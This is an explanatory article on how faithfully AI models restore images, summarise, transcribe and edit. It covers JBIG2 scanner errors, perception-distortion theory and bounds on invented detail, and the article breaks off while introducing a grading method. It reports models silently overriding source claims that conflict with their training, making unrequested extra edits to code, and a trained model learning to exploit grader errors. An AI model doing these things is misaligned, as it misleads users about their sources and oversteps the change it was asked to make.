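# How faithful AI models are when they restore, enlarge, summarise or edit other people's work

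## What it means to restore, condense or edit faithfully

People often ask AI models to sharpen a blurred photograph, cut a long report to a one-page summary, correct the grammar in a draft or fix a bug in a program. The result is faithful if it contains only what the source material supports and changes only what the person asked the model to change. Models often fail at this by inventing detail in photographs, adding claims to summaries that the source does not contain, or rewriting sentences or lines of code that nobody asked them to touch. "Hallucination" usually means content that looks real but has no support in the source, and programmers use "over-editing" for a correction that changes more than it needs to.

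### The Xerox scanners

One of the clearest cases of unfaithful copying came from an office machine that used no AI. In July 2013 the computer scientist David Kriesel scanned a construction plan on a Xerox WorkCentre, which prints, copies and scans. Each room on the plan had a small box giving its floor area. In the scanned file one room had an area of about 22 square metres, while the much larger room next to it had 14. The digits were wrong, although they were crisp and properly laid out. *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents* (Kriesel, 2013) describes how one machine made the same errors on every run and another made different ones each time. In a cost table, a 65 became an 85, which was noticed only because such tables normally list their figures in ascending order.

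The errors came from how the machine compressed the picture, not from text recognition, which Kriesel had switched off. To save space, the software cut the page into small patches, grouped those that looked alike, stored one patch from each group and used it in place of the others. If a small 6 ended up in a group of 8s, the file showed an 8, which looked perfectly sharp because it was copied from elsewhere on the page. The file format, JBIG2, also allows a lossless method that stores the differences between each patch and its replacement so that software can rebuild the page exactly, but Xerox seems to have left that step out.

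Heavy compression usually causes visible blur. Here readers could see no sign of a problem, and nobody could tell afterwards from the file alone which digits had been on the paper.

Xerox knew that this could happen. Francis Tse, a Xerox engineer, pointed customers to a notice beside the "normal" quality setting, which warned that "character substitution errors may occur with some originals", and advised them to use the factory settings instead. Kriesel then reproduced the fault at the factory settings. On 11 August, Rick Dastin conceded for the company in *Update on Scanning Issue* (2013) that a software bug allowed substitutions at those settings too. According to Xerox (2013), the fault affected only scanning to digital files, not copying or printing, and arose with "stress documents" in small or hard-to-read type. Kriesel disputed the claim about type, because small but perfectly readable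 digits had also changed. The bug was eight years old by then and, according to reseller figures, affected hundreds of thousands of machines.

Some current AI systems produce the same sort of clean, wrong copy in a different way. Many organisations now transcribe documents with vision-language models, which process both images and text, instead of traditional optical character recognition (OCR), which reads a page character by character. Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, scrambled or replaced about 5% of the characters in 1,455 pages of text, rendered the pages as images, and had 15 systems transcribe them. Given "prbolem", a vision-language model will often return "problem". The two traditional OCR programs in the test never corrected a scrambled word. Among the vision-language models, restored spellings made up anywhere from none of the errors on scrambled English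 words (Google's Gemini-3-Flash) to 59% (olmOCR-2-7B, a model built specifically for reading documents). Many readers would welcome the corrected spelling, but an editor of historical manuscripts or a lawyer checking a contract needs the text exactly as it appears on the page.

### Three tasks and what to compare them with

Whether an output is faithful depends on what one holds it up against, and that differs between restoring, summarising and editing.

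Restoration and enlargement start from an input that has already lost information, whether through camera shake, shrinking or a scan that took too few measurements. The model's output should be compared with the actual scene or anatomy, but usually no good record of it exists. Developers therefore take good images, degrade them on purpose and score the model's output against the good versions, which serve as the ground truth.

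*Hallucinations in medical devices* (Granstedt, Kc and colleagues, 2025) shows why comparing the result with the original matters. The researchers, who work at the US Food and Drug Administration, shrank a CT scan by a factor of four and had an AI model enlarge it again. The enlarged scan contained two loops of bowel that were not in the patient. They looked normal, so a radiologist could not have detected the error without the full scan. Processing cannot recover a detail that the scanner never measured.

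Summarising leaves information out on purpose. A summary can be checked against the input document, which is complete and available, and every statement in the summary should follow from it. An omission is a fault only when it changes the meaning of what remains, as when "the drug worked in mice" becomes "the drug worked".

Even with the document at hand, it can be hard to decide whether a summary is faithful. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, discuss an article about the golfer Jack Nicklaus, who first wore "a green jacket" in 1963 and collected a sixth in 1986. A model's summary credited Nicklaus with six wins in the Masters Tournament. The Masters winner gets a green jacket, but the article does not explain this. Ding and colleagues call such a sentence "out-dependent", meaning that the document alone does not imply it, but the document and reliable outside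 knowledge together do. About 9% of the summary sentences they examined were of this kind, averaged across models, while about 6% of the sentences from OpenAI's GPT-5 were hallucinated. Deciding how much background knowledge to allow can therefore change a model's score as much as its outright errors do.

A faithful edit makes the requested change and leaves the rest of the input as it was. Someone who asks for spelling corrections should get the same text back with the spelling corrected. If the model also rewrites the opening sentence to make it livelier, the edit is unfaithful, even if the new sentence is better.

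For programs, this comparison can be nearly exact. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) planted small faults in working functions, so they knew that undoing the fault was a minimal patch for each. One function needed a change to a single line. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding input checks, data type conversions and special handling for missing values. Both repairs passed the same five tests, so the difference would be clear to a colleague reviewing the change but not to someone who looked only at test results.

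These standards can't be transferred between tasks, because a good restoration may change every pixel of a photograph, whereas an edit to a contract fails if it introduces even one unrequested word.

### Faithful and true

A summary can be factually accurate but unfaithful to its source. Suppose an author gives the wrong date for a battle and a model corrects it in the summary without saying so. Readers learn the right date, but they wrongly assume the original gave it, and they lose a clue to how careful the author was.

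In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) gave language models short lists of facts about Czech and Slovak subjects, some deliberately false. They told the models to write the lists out as sentences, using only what the lists contained. One list dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, but Meta's Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the historical date.

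When a source makes a false claim, a model can be both faithful and truthful by reporting the claim as written and adding, separately, that it is wrong. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) count an open disclaimer like this as faithful but object to silent corrections.

In the opposite case, the model adds something true. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, describe a model that correctly supplied the year 2016 for a London mayoral election when the article did not give it. They called this a "factual hallucination" and noted that researchers disagreed on whether to tolerate such additions. They themselves welcomed background knowledge if it was correct and made the summary better, though more than 90% of the material their systems brought in from outside the article was wrong. Those systems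 are long obsolete, but researchers still disagree, and the out-dependent category is one attempt to manage this by counting the disputed sentences separately.

Two recent studies give different impressions of how often current models override a source they have reason to doubt. Zahraei and colleagues built 940 pairs of documents. Each pair shared a template, but one document's claim matched what models learn in training and the other's conflicted with it. Every model they tested summarised the conflicting version less faithfully, by between 3.8 and 32.3 percentage points, with the largest gap for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some summaries softened "confirmed" to "claims", and the worst stated the opposite of the source without indicating the change. Kochelka and colleagues found almost no difference across nine models, with false inputs scoring 0.05 points lower than true ones on a five-point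 scale for faithfulness.

The choice of material probably explains much of the difference. When Zahraei and colleagues had models answer a question about each document instead of summarising it, the gap averaged 30.6 points on safety-related claims such as health misinformation and social bias, 9.5 on plain facts and mathematics, and 0.5 on contested questions where the models had no settled answer. Kochelka and colleagues deliberately chose obscure local facts. Even their most accurate model correctly sorted inputs as true, false or fictional only 54% of the time, so the models often had little stored knowledge for the input to conflict with.

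The source's tone also matters. The paired documents read like confident institutional reports, whereas on 328 real social-media posts containing health misinformation, models reversed the claim in only 2 of 4,592 responses and more often failed by hedging. This evidence suggests that silent overriding is mainly a risk when a model has been trained strongly against the kind of claim it has to report, and much less of a risk for facts in general.

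### Additions, losses and alterations

An output can depart from its standard by adding something, losing something or altering something. People who evaluate transcription have long counted errors this way. The word error rate that Lee and colleagues used is

WER = (S + D + I) / N,

where S is the number of substituted words, D the number deleted, I the number inserted and N the number of words in the correct text. The same division works for pictures and programs.

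| | Image | Text | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Addition** | An enlarged CT scan gains two loops of bowel | A summary supplies a year that the article does not give | A one-line bug fix arrives with new checks on the input |
| **Loss** | Noise removal wipes out a small lesion | "Worked in mice" becomes "worked" | A bug fix deletes the line that records errors in a log |
| **Alteration** | A 6 in a scanned table becomes an 8 | The source's 2013 becomes 1620 | A function that sorted a list in place now returns a sorted copy |

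(The lesion, the mice, the log and the sorted list are made-up illustrations. The other five come from the cases above.)

Additions are easier to catch than losses. A reader who doubts an added claim can look for its support in the source, but finding a loss means starting from the source and checking what is missing from the new version. Measures of faithfulness can easily overlook losses. A grader that only checks whether each sentence of a summary has support will give full marks to a summary that omits the document's most important warning.

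### How models learn these habits, and how researchers grade them

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. Developers then train it further, and most attempts to make models more faithful happen at this later stage. For example, Zhu and colleagues tried several of these methods on the same task, teaching a model to repair programs with small changes.

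In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. Zhu and colleagues supplied broken programs together with the smallest correct repair for each.

Preference training uses pairs of answers, one marked as better, and makes the better one more likely relative to the other. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a widely used version. To make the pairs for DPO, the researchers had the model write eight repairs per program, discarded those that failed the tests, and marked the smallest remaining repair as better than the largest.

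In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task, a rule assigns each attempt a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Here the rule added to the reward for passing the tests and subtracted from it for every change beyond the minimal patch. For tasks that no test can check, developers often use a reward model, which is a second model trained on people's preferences to predict which answer they would choose.

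All of these methods pass on whatever their examples or scores favour, including things nobody intended. Zahraei and colleagues followed the open model Tulu 3 70B through training, using the intermediate versions its developers published. Its gap between agreeable and conflicting sources was 4.2 points after supervised fine-tuning and 31.2 after DPO. They suggest the gap grew because the preference pairs marked faithful summaries of objectionable documents as the worse answer. In a further experiment, they rebuilt the pairs to mark the faithful summary as the better answer and reran only the DPO stage. The gap fell from 21.6 points to 10.7, which supports their explanation but leaves about half of the gap unexplained. They caution that their evidence cannot separate the effect of DPO itself from the effect of the preferences used in training.

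Scoring thousands of outputs by hand is slow, so researchers commonly have one model grade another. *Averaging Bias* (2026) includes a typical set of instructions. The grading model receives a document and one sentence from a summary. It must answer 1 if the document directly supports or trivially implies every factual claim in the sentence, and 0 otherwise, including in doubtful cases. Under that rule, the sentence about Nicklaus and the Masters would probably fail.

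Graders make errors that can be hard to spot. Kochelka and colleagues checked several grading models against marks they had given by hand. DeepSeek V4 Pro came within one point of the human mark 81% of the time on the sample they had used to tune its instructions. Yet its scores put the penalty for false inputs at 0.18 points, more than three times the 0.05 from Kimi K3's scores, which agreed with the human marks more closely. If the researchers had used only DeepSeek, they could have reported a clear effect that was mostly a product of the grader. Such errors matter more when the scores also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, because the model being trained learns to produce whatever the grader scores highly, even where the grader is wrong.

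## Why restoring lost detail requires guessing

When an input has lost information, several originals could have produced it, and the model cannot determine which one did. It can blend the possibilities, which gives a blurry picture, or pick one, which gives a sharp picture that may be wrong. The two extra loops of bowel appeared in the enlarged CT scan because the model picked a possibility that was wrong.

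### Many originals, one input

Researchers usually write the problem as

y = f(x) + e,

where x is the original, f is the forward model (the process that degrades the original), e is noise and y is the input. They call the task of working back from y to x an inverse problem, and they call it ill-posed when y does not settle what x was. All the realistic originals that could have produced a given input, allowing for noise, make up its feasible set.

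Suppose a camera records only the average brightness of two neighbouring pixels, on a scale from 0 (black) to 10 (white), and the reading is 5. Suppose also that in real pictures such a pair always forms an edge, which is equally often dark then light, (2, 8), or light then dark, (8, 2). Both pairs fit the reading, so no calculation from it can show which one was in front of the camera. *Amortised MAP Inference for Image Super-resolution* (2016) used a similar pair of pixels to explain why enlarged photographs come out blurred.

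Real images pose the same problem on a larger scale. Enlarging a photograph fourfold in each direction means producing 16 pixels for every one in the input.

### Why squared error produces blur

Many restoration networks learn from pairs of degraded images and originals. Training adjusts the network to reduce the mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between its pixel values and the true ones. If a network answers (a, b) whenever the reading is 5, its expected squared error is

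½[(a − 2)² + (b − 8)²] + ½[(a − 8)² + (b − 2)²] = 18 + (a − 5)² + (b − 5)².

The 18 stays the same whatever the network outputs. The other two terms are zero at (5, 5), so training pushes the network towards a flat grey that never occurs in real pictures. Choosing (2, 8) or (8, 2) gives an average error of 36, because the error is 0 when the choice is right and 72 when it is wrong.

The answer with the lowest expected squared error is the posterior mean, the average of all possible originals weighted by how probable each is given the input. If an edge could lie in any of several places, averaging those possibilities produces a soft ramp, which people see as blur. In *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, Blau and Michaeli (2017) added noise to a grid of 100 handwritten digits and computed the posterior mean. The result contained smudges that matched no digit in the collection. According to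 the survey *MRI Super-Resolution with Deep Learning* (2025), the most widely used training objectives still smooth away fine detail that doctors may need.

A different error measure doesn't reliably help. If the network minimises absolute differences instead of squared ones, every answer on the line from (2, 8) through (5, 5) to (8, 2) has the same expected error, so training doesn't favour a sharp answer over a grey one. An all-or-nothing score, which counts any inexact answer as a failure, favours sharp answers. But if (2, 8) is even slightly more common than (8, 2), the best score comes from always answering (2, 8), and light-to-dark edges disappear from the restored pictures. Blau and Michaeli proved that this weakness is general. Even if minimising some error measure gives realistic results on one problem, an arbitrarily small change to the problem can spoil them.

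### Why generative models produce sharp guesses

Generative models learn what real images look like and produce new ones of the same kind. *Photo-Realistic Single Image Super-Resolution Using a Generative Adversarial Network* (2016) applied one such method to enlargement. A second network is trained to distinguish restored images from real ones, and the restoring network is trained to produce images that the second network classifies as real. Since no real pair of pixels is (5, 5), the second network soon learns to classify that pair as restored, so the restoring network has to produce an edge.

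Diffusion models start from random noise and turn it into a realistic image in many small steps. When they restore an image, the steps also steer the result towards agreement with the input. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Stage-wise Distortion-Perception Traversal in Zero-shot Inverse Problems with Diffusion Models*, describe the usual aim, which is to draw a sample from the posterior distribution

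p(x | y) ∝ p(x) p(y | x).

Here p(x) is how common an image is among real ones, and p(y | x) is how likely that image is to produce the input. Both factors are the same for (2, 8) and (8, 2), so an ideal diffusion model returns each of them half the time, depending on its starting noise. The user gets a crisp edge with no warning that the input doesn't determine which way the edge faces, unless they run the model again and get the opposite result.

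### The perception-distortion tradeoff

Distortion is the measured difference between a restored image and its original. Perceptual quality is how closely restored images, as a group, resemble real ones. Blau and Michaeli define it by how well the best possible judge can tell restored images from real ones. Perceptual quality is perfect if that judge is right only half the time. In the two-pixel example, the judge would recognise the grey answer as restored every time.

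They proved that, for any measure of distortion, the best attainable perceptual quality never gets worse as more distortion is allowed. Near the limit, a restorer can therefore become more accurate only by becoming less realistic, and vice versa. For most ways of comparing the two groups of images, the tradeoff is also harshest at the extremes. When a restorer is already very accurate or very realistic, a small further gain in that quality requires a large sacrifice of the other.

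The theorem also implies that perfect perceptual quality never requires more than twice the lowest possible distortion, measured as squared error. Blau and Michaeli compared 16 programs for fourfold enlargement and found none that was both highly accurate and highly realistic. The most realistic programs had root-mean-square errors nearly √2 times those of the most accurate, or about twice the squared error. Newer models have since replaced all 16, but the theorem applies to any method.

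Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, found the exact shape of the curve for squared error:

D(P) = D* + (max(P* − P, 0))².

D* is the lowest possible expected squared error. P is the Wasserstein-2 distance between restored images and real images as groups, with 0 meaning a perfect match, and P* is that distance for the posterior mean. The Wasserstein-2 distance is the square root of the smallest average squared difference that can be achieved by pairing restored images with real ones.

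On the two pixels, D* is 18. The grey output is a squared distance of 18 from either real pair, so P* is √18. For perfectly realistic outputs, P is 0 and the formula gives 18 + 18 = 36, the average squared error from choosing an edge at random. Freirich and colleagues also proved that blending a perfectly realistic restorer with the posterior mean, in the right proportion, gives the lowest possible error for any P between 0 and P*. An equal blend turns (2, 8) into (3.5, 6.5). This halves P, and the formula gives 18 + 18/4 = 22.5, which matches direct calculation.

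| Answer to a reading of 5 | Average of the two pixels | Expected squared error | Distance from real pairs, P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always (5, 5) | 5 | 18 | 4.24 |
| Halfway: (3.5, 6.5) or (6.5, 3.5) at random | 5 | 22.5 | 2.12 |
| (2, 8) or (8, 2) at random | 5 | 36 | 0 |
| Always (2, 8) | 5 | 36 | 6 |

A restorer that always answers (2, 8) does worse than plain grey on both counts. Each of its outputs looks real, but as a group they lack half of what real pictures contain. The halfway answer, (3.5, 6.5), scores well on P because it is close to a real pair, but it never occurs in real pictures, so a perfect judge would catch it every time. How realistic a compromise looks therefore depends on how one measures realism.

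The two-pixel example is also extreme, because the reading fixes the pixels' average exactly but gives no information about their difference. Real inputs usually contain some information about the missing detail. Freirich and colleagues show that in such cases there is usually a perfectly realistic restorer with less than twice the minimum error, and so with less error than random draws from the posterior.

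Developers can now let users choose between sharpness and accuracy. Zilberstein, Mardani and Segarra (2026), in *Flow Map Denoisers*, built a model with one setting that adjusts the result from blurred and accurate to sharp and less faithful. They proved that the model achieves the best possible trade-off between the two when the data have a simple bell-shaped distribution, and found similar behaviour when removing noise from photographs of faces. Zhang and colleagues start from a smooth estimate, add noise back and let a diffusion model fill in detail. Adding more noise makes the result sharper but less accurate. Neither method can do better than the best possible trade-off.

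### Sharpness and uncertainty

A related result concerns how unpredictable the errors are. Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024), in *Looks Too Good To Be True*, measure the uncertainty of a restoration by how widely its errors spread, using a quantity from information theory called entropy power:

N = e^(2h/d) / (2πe),

where h is the entropy and d is the number of values in the image. The entropy power of the original, given the input, is what they call the inherent uncertainty of the problem. They proved that a restorer with perfect perceptual quality has at least twice this uncertainty in its errors.

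The doubling happens because a perfectly realistic output is a fresh draw from the same possibilities as the original. The error is the difference between two independent draws, so it contains the randomness of both. For the two pixels, the error of the grey answer is either (3, −3) or (−3, 3), which is one bit of entropy. If the restorer picks an edge at random, the error is zero half the time and (6, −6) or (−6, 6) a quarter of the time each, which is 1.5 bits.

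The theorem applies to continuous quantities. With only two possible originals, the inherent uncertainty as Cohen and colleagues define it is zero, so a limit of twice that uncertainty is not useful. They require the restored images to match the possible originals for each input separately, which is a stricter notion of perceptual quality than Blau and Michaeli's requirement of an overall match. Their exact curve assumes that the mismatch is measured by the Rényi divergence of order ½, and they conjecture that curves of the same form hold for other measures.

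Their experiments on enlarging images and filling in missing areas fit the theory, since no model combined high realism with low uncertainty. But entropy is very hard to estimate for whole images, so they plotted an upper bound on it. They also use uncertainty as a stand-in for hallucination, although the two are less closely linked than the mathematics suggests, because widely spread errors can be formless noise as well as false objects. The theorem is therefore stronger evidence that realistic restorations are hard to rely on than it is for any particular amount of invented content in them.

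### What a check against the input can rule out

One safeguard is to degrade the output again and check that the result matches the input, within the noise. Researchers call this property data consistency. The check rules out the answer (3, 8), for example, because it averages 5.5 rather than 5. But every answer in the table averages 5, so the grey, halfway and sharp answers all pass, whether or not they are right.

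When the forward model is linear, as blurring, shrinking and partial scanning often are, the reason is easy to write down. *Consecutive Posterior Fusion for Diffusive Recovery of Unobservable Image Structures* (2026) splits each consistent restoration into two parts,

x = K†y + z,

where K is the forward model in matrix form, K†y is the part that the measurements determine, and z is anything the forward model turns into zero. Mathematicians call the set of all such z the null space, or kernel. For a reading of 5, K†y is (5, 5), and z can be (t, −t) for any number t. The measurement leaves t completely open, so whatever value the model gives it comes from what the model learned about other images.

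*Explorable Super Resolution* (2019) presented software that lets a user browse possible enlargements of one small image. Some of them show entirely different things, yet all shrink back to the same input. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) distinguishes artefacts that look wrong from plausible details that the measurement does not support. A viewer can spot the artefacts, but neither a viewer nor a consistency check can reliably find the unsupported details.

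*DM4CT* (2026) compared diffusion models for CT scans. Methods that loosely enforced consistency with the scan measurements often put more material into the null space (the part of an image that the measurements don't capture) than methods that enforced it strictly.

A restorer that is both perfectly consistent and perfectly realistic must also be random. Ohayon, Adrai and colleagues (2022), in *Reasons for the Superiority of Stochastic Estimators over Deterministic Ones*, proved that only a restorer that samples from the posterior has both properties. A program that always returns the same output for the same input can come close, but only by behaving erratically. In their example, points are scattered over a disc, and the restorer receives a point's horizontal position and must supply the vertical one. To cover the disc with one answer per input, its output has to zigzag up and down, so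 a tiny shift in the input can change the output greatly. When the researchers trained such restorers to be steadier, the outputs covered less of the disc.

Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020), in *The troublesome kernel*, had reached a similar conclusion by studying accuracy instead of realism. If two images differ only in a detail that barely changes the forward model's output, a network receives almost the same input for both. To restore both correctly, it must turn a tiny difference in input into a large difference in output, which makes it unstable. A stable network has to get at least one of them wrong, by adding a detail or removing one. In one test, a network trained to reconstruct ellipses from simulated X-ray measurements was tried on an image that also contained a small bird and a logo. It washed out both and distorted the ellipse next to them.

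### How much a restorer must invent

Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, extend this work by quantifying the unavoidable error. They measure the diameter of the feasible set, the distance between its two most different members. For a reading of 5, that is the distance from (2, 8) to (8, 2), which is √72, or about 8.49.

Whatever the restorer returns, at least one of those two extreme originals is half the diameter away or more. No output can guarantee a smaller error than the grey answer, which lies √18, exactly half the diameter, from each edge. *Average Kernel Sizes* (2025) shows that the lowest achievable average error lies between half of a suitably averaged diameter and the whole of it.

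An error of this size need not be an invention, as the grey answer shows. Iagaru and colleagues use the term "detail transfer" for errors that are. A restorer transfers a false detail of size η onto an original x when three conditions hold:

- The original with the detail added is itself a realistic image.
- For some range of noise, the restorer's outputs all lie within η of that false image, and the output furthest from the true original is at least η away.
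- For at least one noise value in that range, the false image is among the outputs.

If the original is (8, 2) and the restorer returns (2, 8), the transferred detail is (−6, 6).

Their main theorem applies to restorers whose outputs are realistic, data-consistent and concentrated, meaning that outputs for the same input differ little. Such a restorer must transfer a detail onto at least one possible original, at any size η below half the diameter of the feasible set and no smaller than the spread of its outputs. This is because some possible original lies at least half a diameter from the output. If that was the true one, the output differs from it by something that looks real and fits the input. The difference can be as large as the full diameter but no larger, because a realistic and data-consistent output is itself in the feasible set.

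The theorem does not apply to two kinds of restorer. A restorer that returns the grey answer is exempt because that answer is not realistic, although the limit on error still applies. A restorer that returns both (2, 8) and (8, 2) is exempt because its outputs are not concentrated, but the theorem applies if an app shows its user only one of them.

The theorem guarantees only that some original consistent with the input would make a sharp output wrong. The output can still be right. For example, a program that always answers (2, 8) is right half the time.

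A data-consistent restorer can transfer only details that change the measurement by no more than twice the noise level. Training on deliberately noisy inputs, a common way to make networks steadier, does not prevent such transfers, because a restorer whose output hardly changes with noise also transfers details. Very high accuracy on one image can be a warning sign, because a restorer that reproduces (2, 8) perfectly from a reading of 5 must fail on (8, 2), which gives the same reading. Iagaru and colleagues turn this into a test for hallucination that does not require the true original.

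Lowering the limit requires a smaller feasible set, not a better network, and shrinking the set usually takes more or better measurements. A separate reading from either of the two pixels would remove the ambiguity.

To estimate the diameter for a particular input, the researchers start from a collection of sample images:

1. Degrade every sample image with the forward model.
2. Keep the samples whose degraded versions match the input to within the noise.
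3. Measure the distance between each pair of samples that remain, and take the largest.

A sample contains only members of the feasible set and may miss the extreme ones, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. It approaches the true diameter as the collection grows, provided the collection covers every kind of realistic image. Half the estimate is therefore a safe lower limit on the worst-case error, but the full estimate may be too low to serve as an upper limit.

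### Digits, brain scans and satellite images

Iagaru and colleagues tried these ideas on three kinds of image. For handwritten digits, they shrank pictures from 28 by 28 pixels to 12 by 12 and trained the same network three times, with noise levels of 0, 0.3 and 0.6 in the small images. They left all 1s, 3s and 4s out of training.

Without noise, no two digits in the collection shrink to exactly the same small image, so the estimated diameters are zero. The network restored the first 100 test digits almost perfectly, including kinds missing from its training data. The most similar small images differed by 0.2 to 0.4, so noise of 0.3 made some of them indistinguishable, and some digits were restored incorrectly. At 0.6 the errors were more frequent and more serious. One 4 was restored as a clear 9, which still matched the input to within the noise. The gaps in the training data probably made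 such swaps more likely, but they cannot fully explain them, because the noise-free network had the same gaps in its training data.

Pairs were harder to find in brain scans. The researchers searched more than 16,500 MRI slices, simulating scans eight times faster than normal, and found no two similar enough to count as the same input. They had to build pairs by hand, taking a detail from one scan, removing the part the scanner would have registered, and pasting the rest into another scan.

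In this way they added blood vessels to one image, removed some from another and added a pineal cyst, a fluid-filled sac deep in the brain, to a third. All three images looked realistic, but a standard reconstruction network showed none of the changes. If a patient had really had that cyst, the network would have erased it. Much of a larger mass, however, would have registered in the scanner's data, and without that part, what remained no longer looked like the original mass. A data-consistent network therefore could not have invented that mass, so the method can also show when a detail can be trusted.

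For a numerical test, they made 2,000 pairs of scans that differed only in the central ventricle, a fluid-filled space, and kept 1,686 after removing unsuitable ones. The network's worst-case error was usually more than half the estimated diameter, but of the same order of magnitude. In some cases it exceeded the full estimated diameter, as expected when the estimate uses only two images.

In the satellite test, a diffusion model sharpened Europe's Sentinel-2 satellite pictures from 10 metres per pixel to 2.5. With only 179 image pairs, matches between whole pictures were very unlikely, so the researchers searched more than 160,000 small patches cut from them. This time the search worked without manual help. By editing images by hand, they also found that the low-resolution picture showed whether a group of houses was there, but not whether certain buildings were intact or damaged.

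On the patches, the diffusion model's worst-case error was close to half the diameter. The researchers take this to mean that the model stayed near the middle of the feasible set and avoided sharp detail, much like the grey answer. The result confirms the limit on error but only weakly supports the theorem about invented detail. That theorem assumes realistic outputs, so it does not apply if the model produced blurred compromises.

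### What the bounds leave open

The size of a hallucination depends on how the distance between images is measured. A false detail a few pixels wide hardly changes the average error over a whole image. Iagaru and colleagues therefore measure distance only within a chosen region, such as the ventricle. This works well when someone knows where to look, but much less well for a doctor who doesn't know where an anomaly might be.

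The estimate also depends on the sample images. If the collection contains no cysts, the feasible set will seem to contain none either, and the estimated diameter will be too small. If no sample matches the input, as happened with the unedited brain scans, the automatic search produces no estimate. The theorems assume that outputs are realistic, and there is no general way to verify this. The hand-editing method works only with a known, linear forward model.

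The diameter also doesn't reflect probability, so a large diameter shows that a serious mistake is possible but not that it is likely. If dark-to-light edges were a million times more common than light-to-dark ones, the distance between (2, 8) and (8, 2) would be the same, although guessing (2, 8) would almost always be right. In practice, the satellite search sometimes offered farmland as an alternative for a patch in the middle of a forest. The small patch was consistent with farmland, but its surroundings made farmland unlikely.

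The distance between two images also doesn't show which details matter. A change in the texture of a lawn may cover more pixels than a cyst on a scan and still not matter. Iagaru and colleagues leave it to experts in each field to decide what size and kind of false detail would do harm.

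## Measuring and reducing invented detail in enlarged photographs

When an app enlarges a photograph, a false texture in a lawn usually does no harm, but a false digit in a house number can send someone to the wrong door. Developers of generative super-resolution, in which a model adds plausible fine detail, use scores to compare models and, increasingly, to train them. These scores need to reflect how much harm a false detail can do, but the ones developers have relied on for years mostly do not.

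### What the standard scores compute

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts the mean squared error (MSE) on a logarithmic scale:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(M² / MSE),

where M is the largest possible pixel value. The unit is the decibel, and higher is better. Like the MSE itself, PSNR barely registers a small false detail. Suppose an enlarged photograph of 512 by 512 pixels is perfect except for one digit, where 100 pixels are black instead of white or the reverse. Its PSNR is 34.2. A copy with the right digit that is 5% too bright throughout gets only 26.0.

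PSNR also favours blur, as squared error does. If the original in the two-pixel example is (2, 8), the flat grey answer scores 10.5 decibels and a sharp edge facing the wrong way scores 4.4.

Structural similarity (SSIM) compares the two images in small windows. In each window, it combines the differences in average brightness, contrast and the pattern of light and dark, then averages the results over all the windows. This makes it more tolerant of a slight change in brightness, but a false digit still affects only a few windows out of thousands.

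LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) runs both images through a neural network trained to recognise objects and measures the difference between the network's internal activations. Its developers fitted the weights to people's judgements of similarity, and a lower score means the images are more alike. LPIPS tolerates small shifts in texture that would raise the squared error, but false lettering can also get a low score if its texture is similar to that of the real lettering.

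MUSIQ is a network trained on people's quality ratings. It predicts how good a picture looks, on a scale of roughly 0 to 100, without comparing it to an original. CLIP-IQA also works without an original. These scores are convenient because most photographs that people want to enlarge have no sharper version to compare with. However, they don't measure whether the detail is correct, so a crisp sign can score well even if the name on it is wrong.

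In one example from *VHA* (Ryou, Ha and colleagues, 2026), PSNR gave the better score to an enlargement that had turned a building into a rock formation. In another, MUSIQ gave the better score to a picture in which the model had changed the texture of some knitting.

### Hallucination Score: a grading prompt

Ren, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Score*, asked a general-purpose AI model to look for false content directly. They define hallucination in two parts:

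- Anything in the enlargement that could not plausibly have been present in the small input image is a hallucination.
- Anything that differs from the original is a hallucination to the extent that a viewer would recognise it as wrong.

The second part gives little weight to new texture that looks natural and a lot to a distorted face or a boat added to open water. This is narrower than the usual meaning of "hallucination". False details that look natural are often the most dangerous, and Ren and colleagues acknowledge that their method reduces implausible hallucinations but may leave plausible ones.

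The grader is OpenAI's GPT-4o. It receives the original, the small input and the enlargement, along with instructions to concentrate on added details that change the meaning of the scene or look jarring. Blur and missing detail should not count against the enlargement. GPT-4o then explains its reasoning briefly and gives a score:

- **1:** several severe hallucinations, such as invented objects, wrong text or distorted faces
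- **2:** noticeable hallucinations that clearly change the meaning or spoil the picture
- **3:** minor additions, usually in texture
- **4:** tiny discrepancies that only careful inspection reveals
- **5:** no hallucinations

One enlargement scored 1 because it turned a park with dry ground into a waterside landscape. Another turned a framed portrait of a dog into a portrait of a person.

The prompt covers less than the definition. It doesn't include a check that the enlargement could be shrunk back to the input, and it describes hallucinations only as additions. The researchers' list of hallucination types includes removing people from a distant view, but a grader following the prompt literally might not count that as a hallucination.

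To test the score, the researchers had 11 people rate 276 enlargements, made by three diffusion models from the same 92 small images. GPT-4o's scores had a rank correlation of 0.54 with the average human rating, where 1 means that both put the images in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. GPT-4o's scores were typically about as far from the average rating as an individual rater's were. The researchers caution that with fewer than 500 images the correlations show trends rather than exact values.

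They then had GPT-4o grade 3,000 enlargements from each of four models. It gave a 1 or a 2 to 57% of PASD's images, 38% of SeeSR's and 25% of StableSR's. All three are diffusion models from 2024. Swin2SR, which is not generative and tends to blur, had the lowest share, at 19%.

Across these 12,000 images, the older scores correlated only weakly with GPT-4o's ratings, at 0.25 for squared error, 0.22 for SSIM and 0.17 for LPIPS. The correlation for MUSIQ was −0.23, so pictures that scored higher for appearance tended to contain more false content.

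### VHA: questions about both images

A single grade doesn't show how much each error contributed to it. Ryou and colleagues instead break the comparison into many small questions, a method they call VQA-based Hallucination Assessment (VHA). VQA stands for visual question answering, the task of answering questions about a picture.

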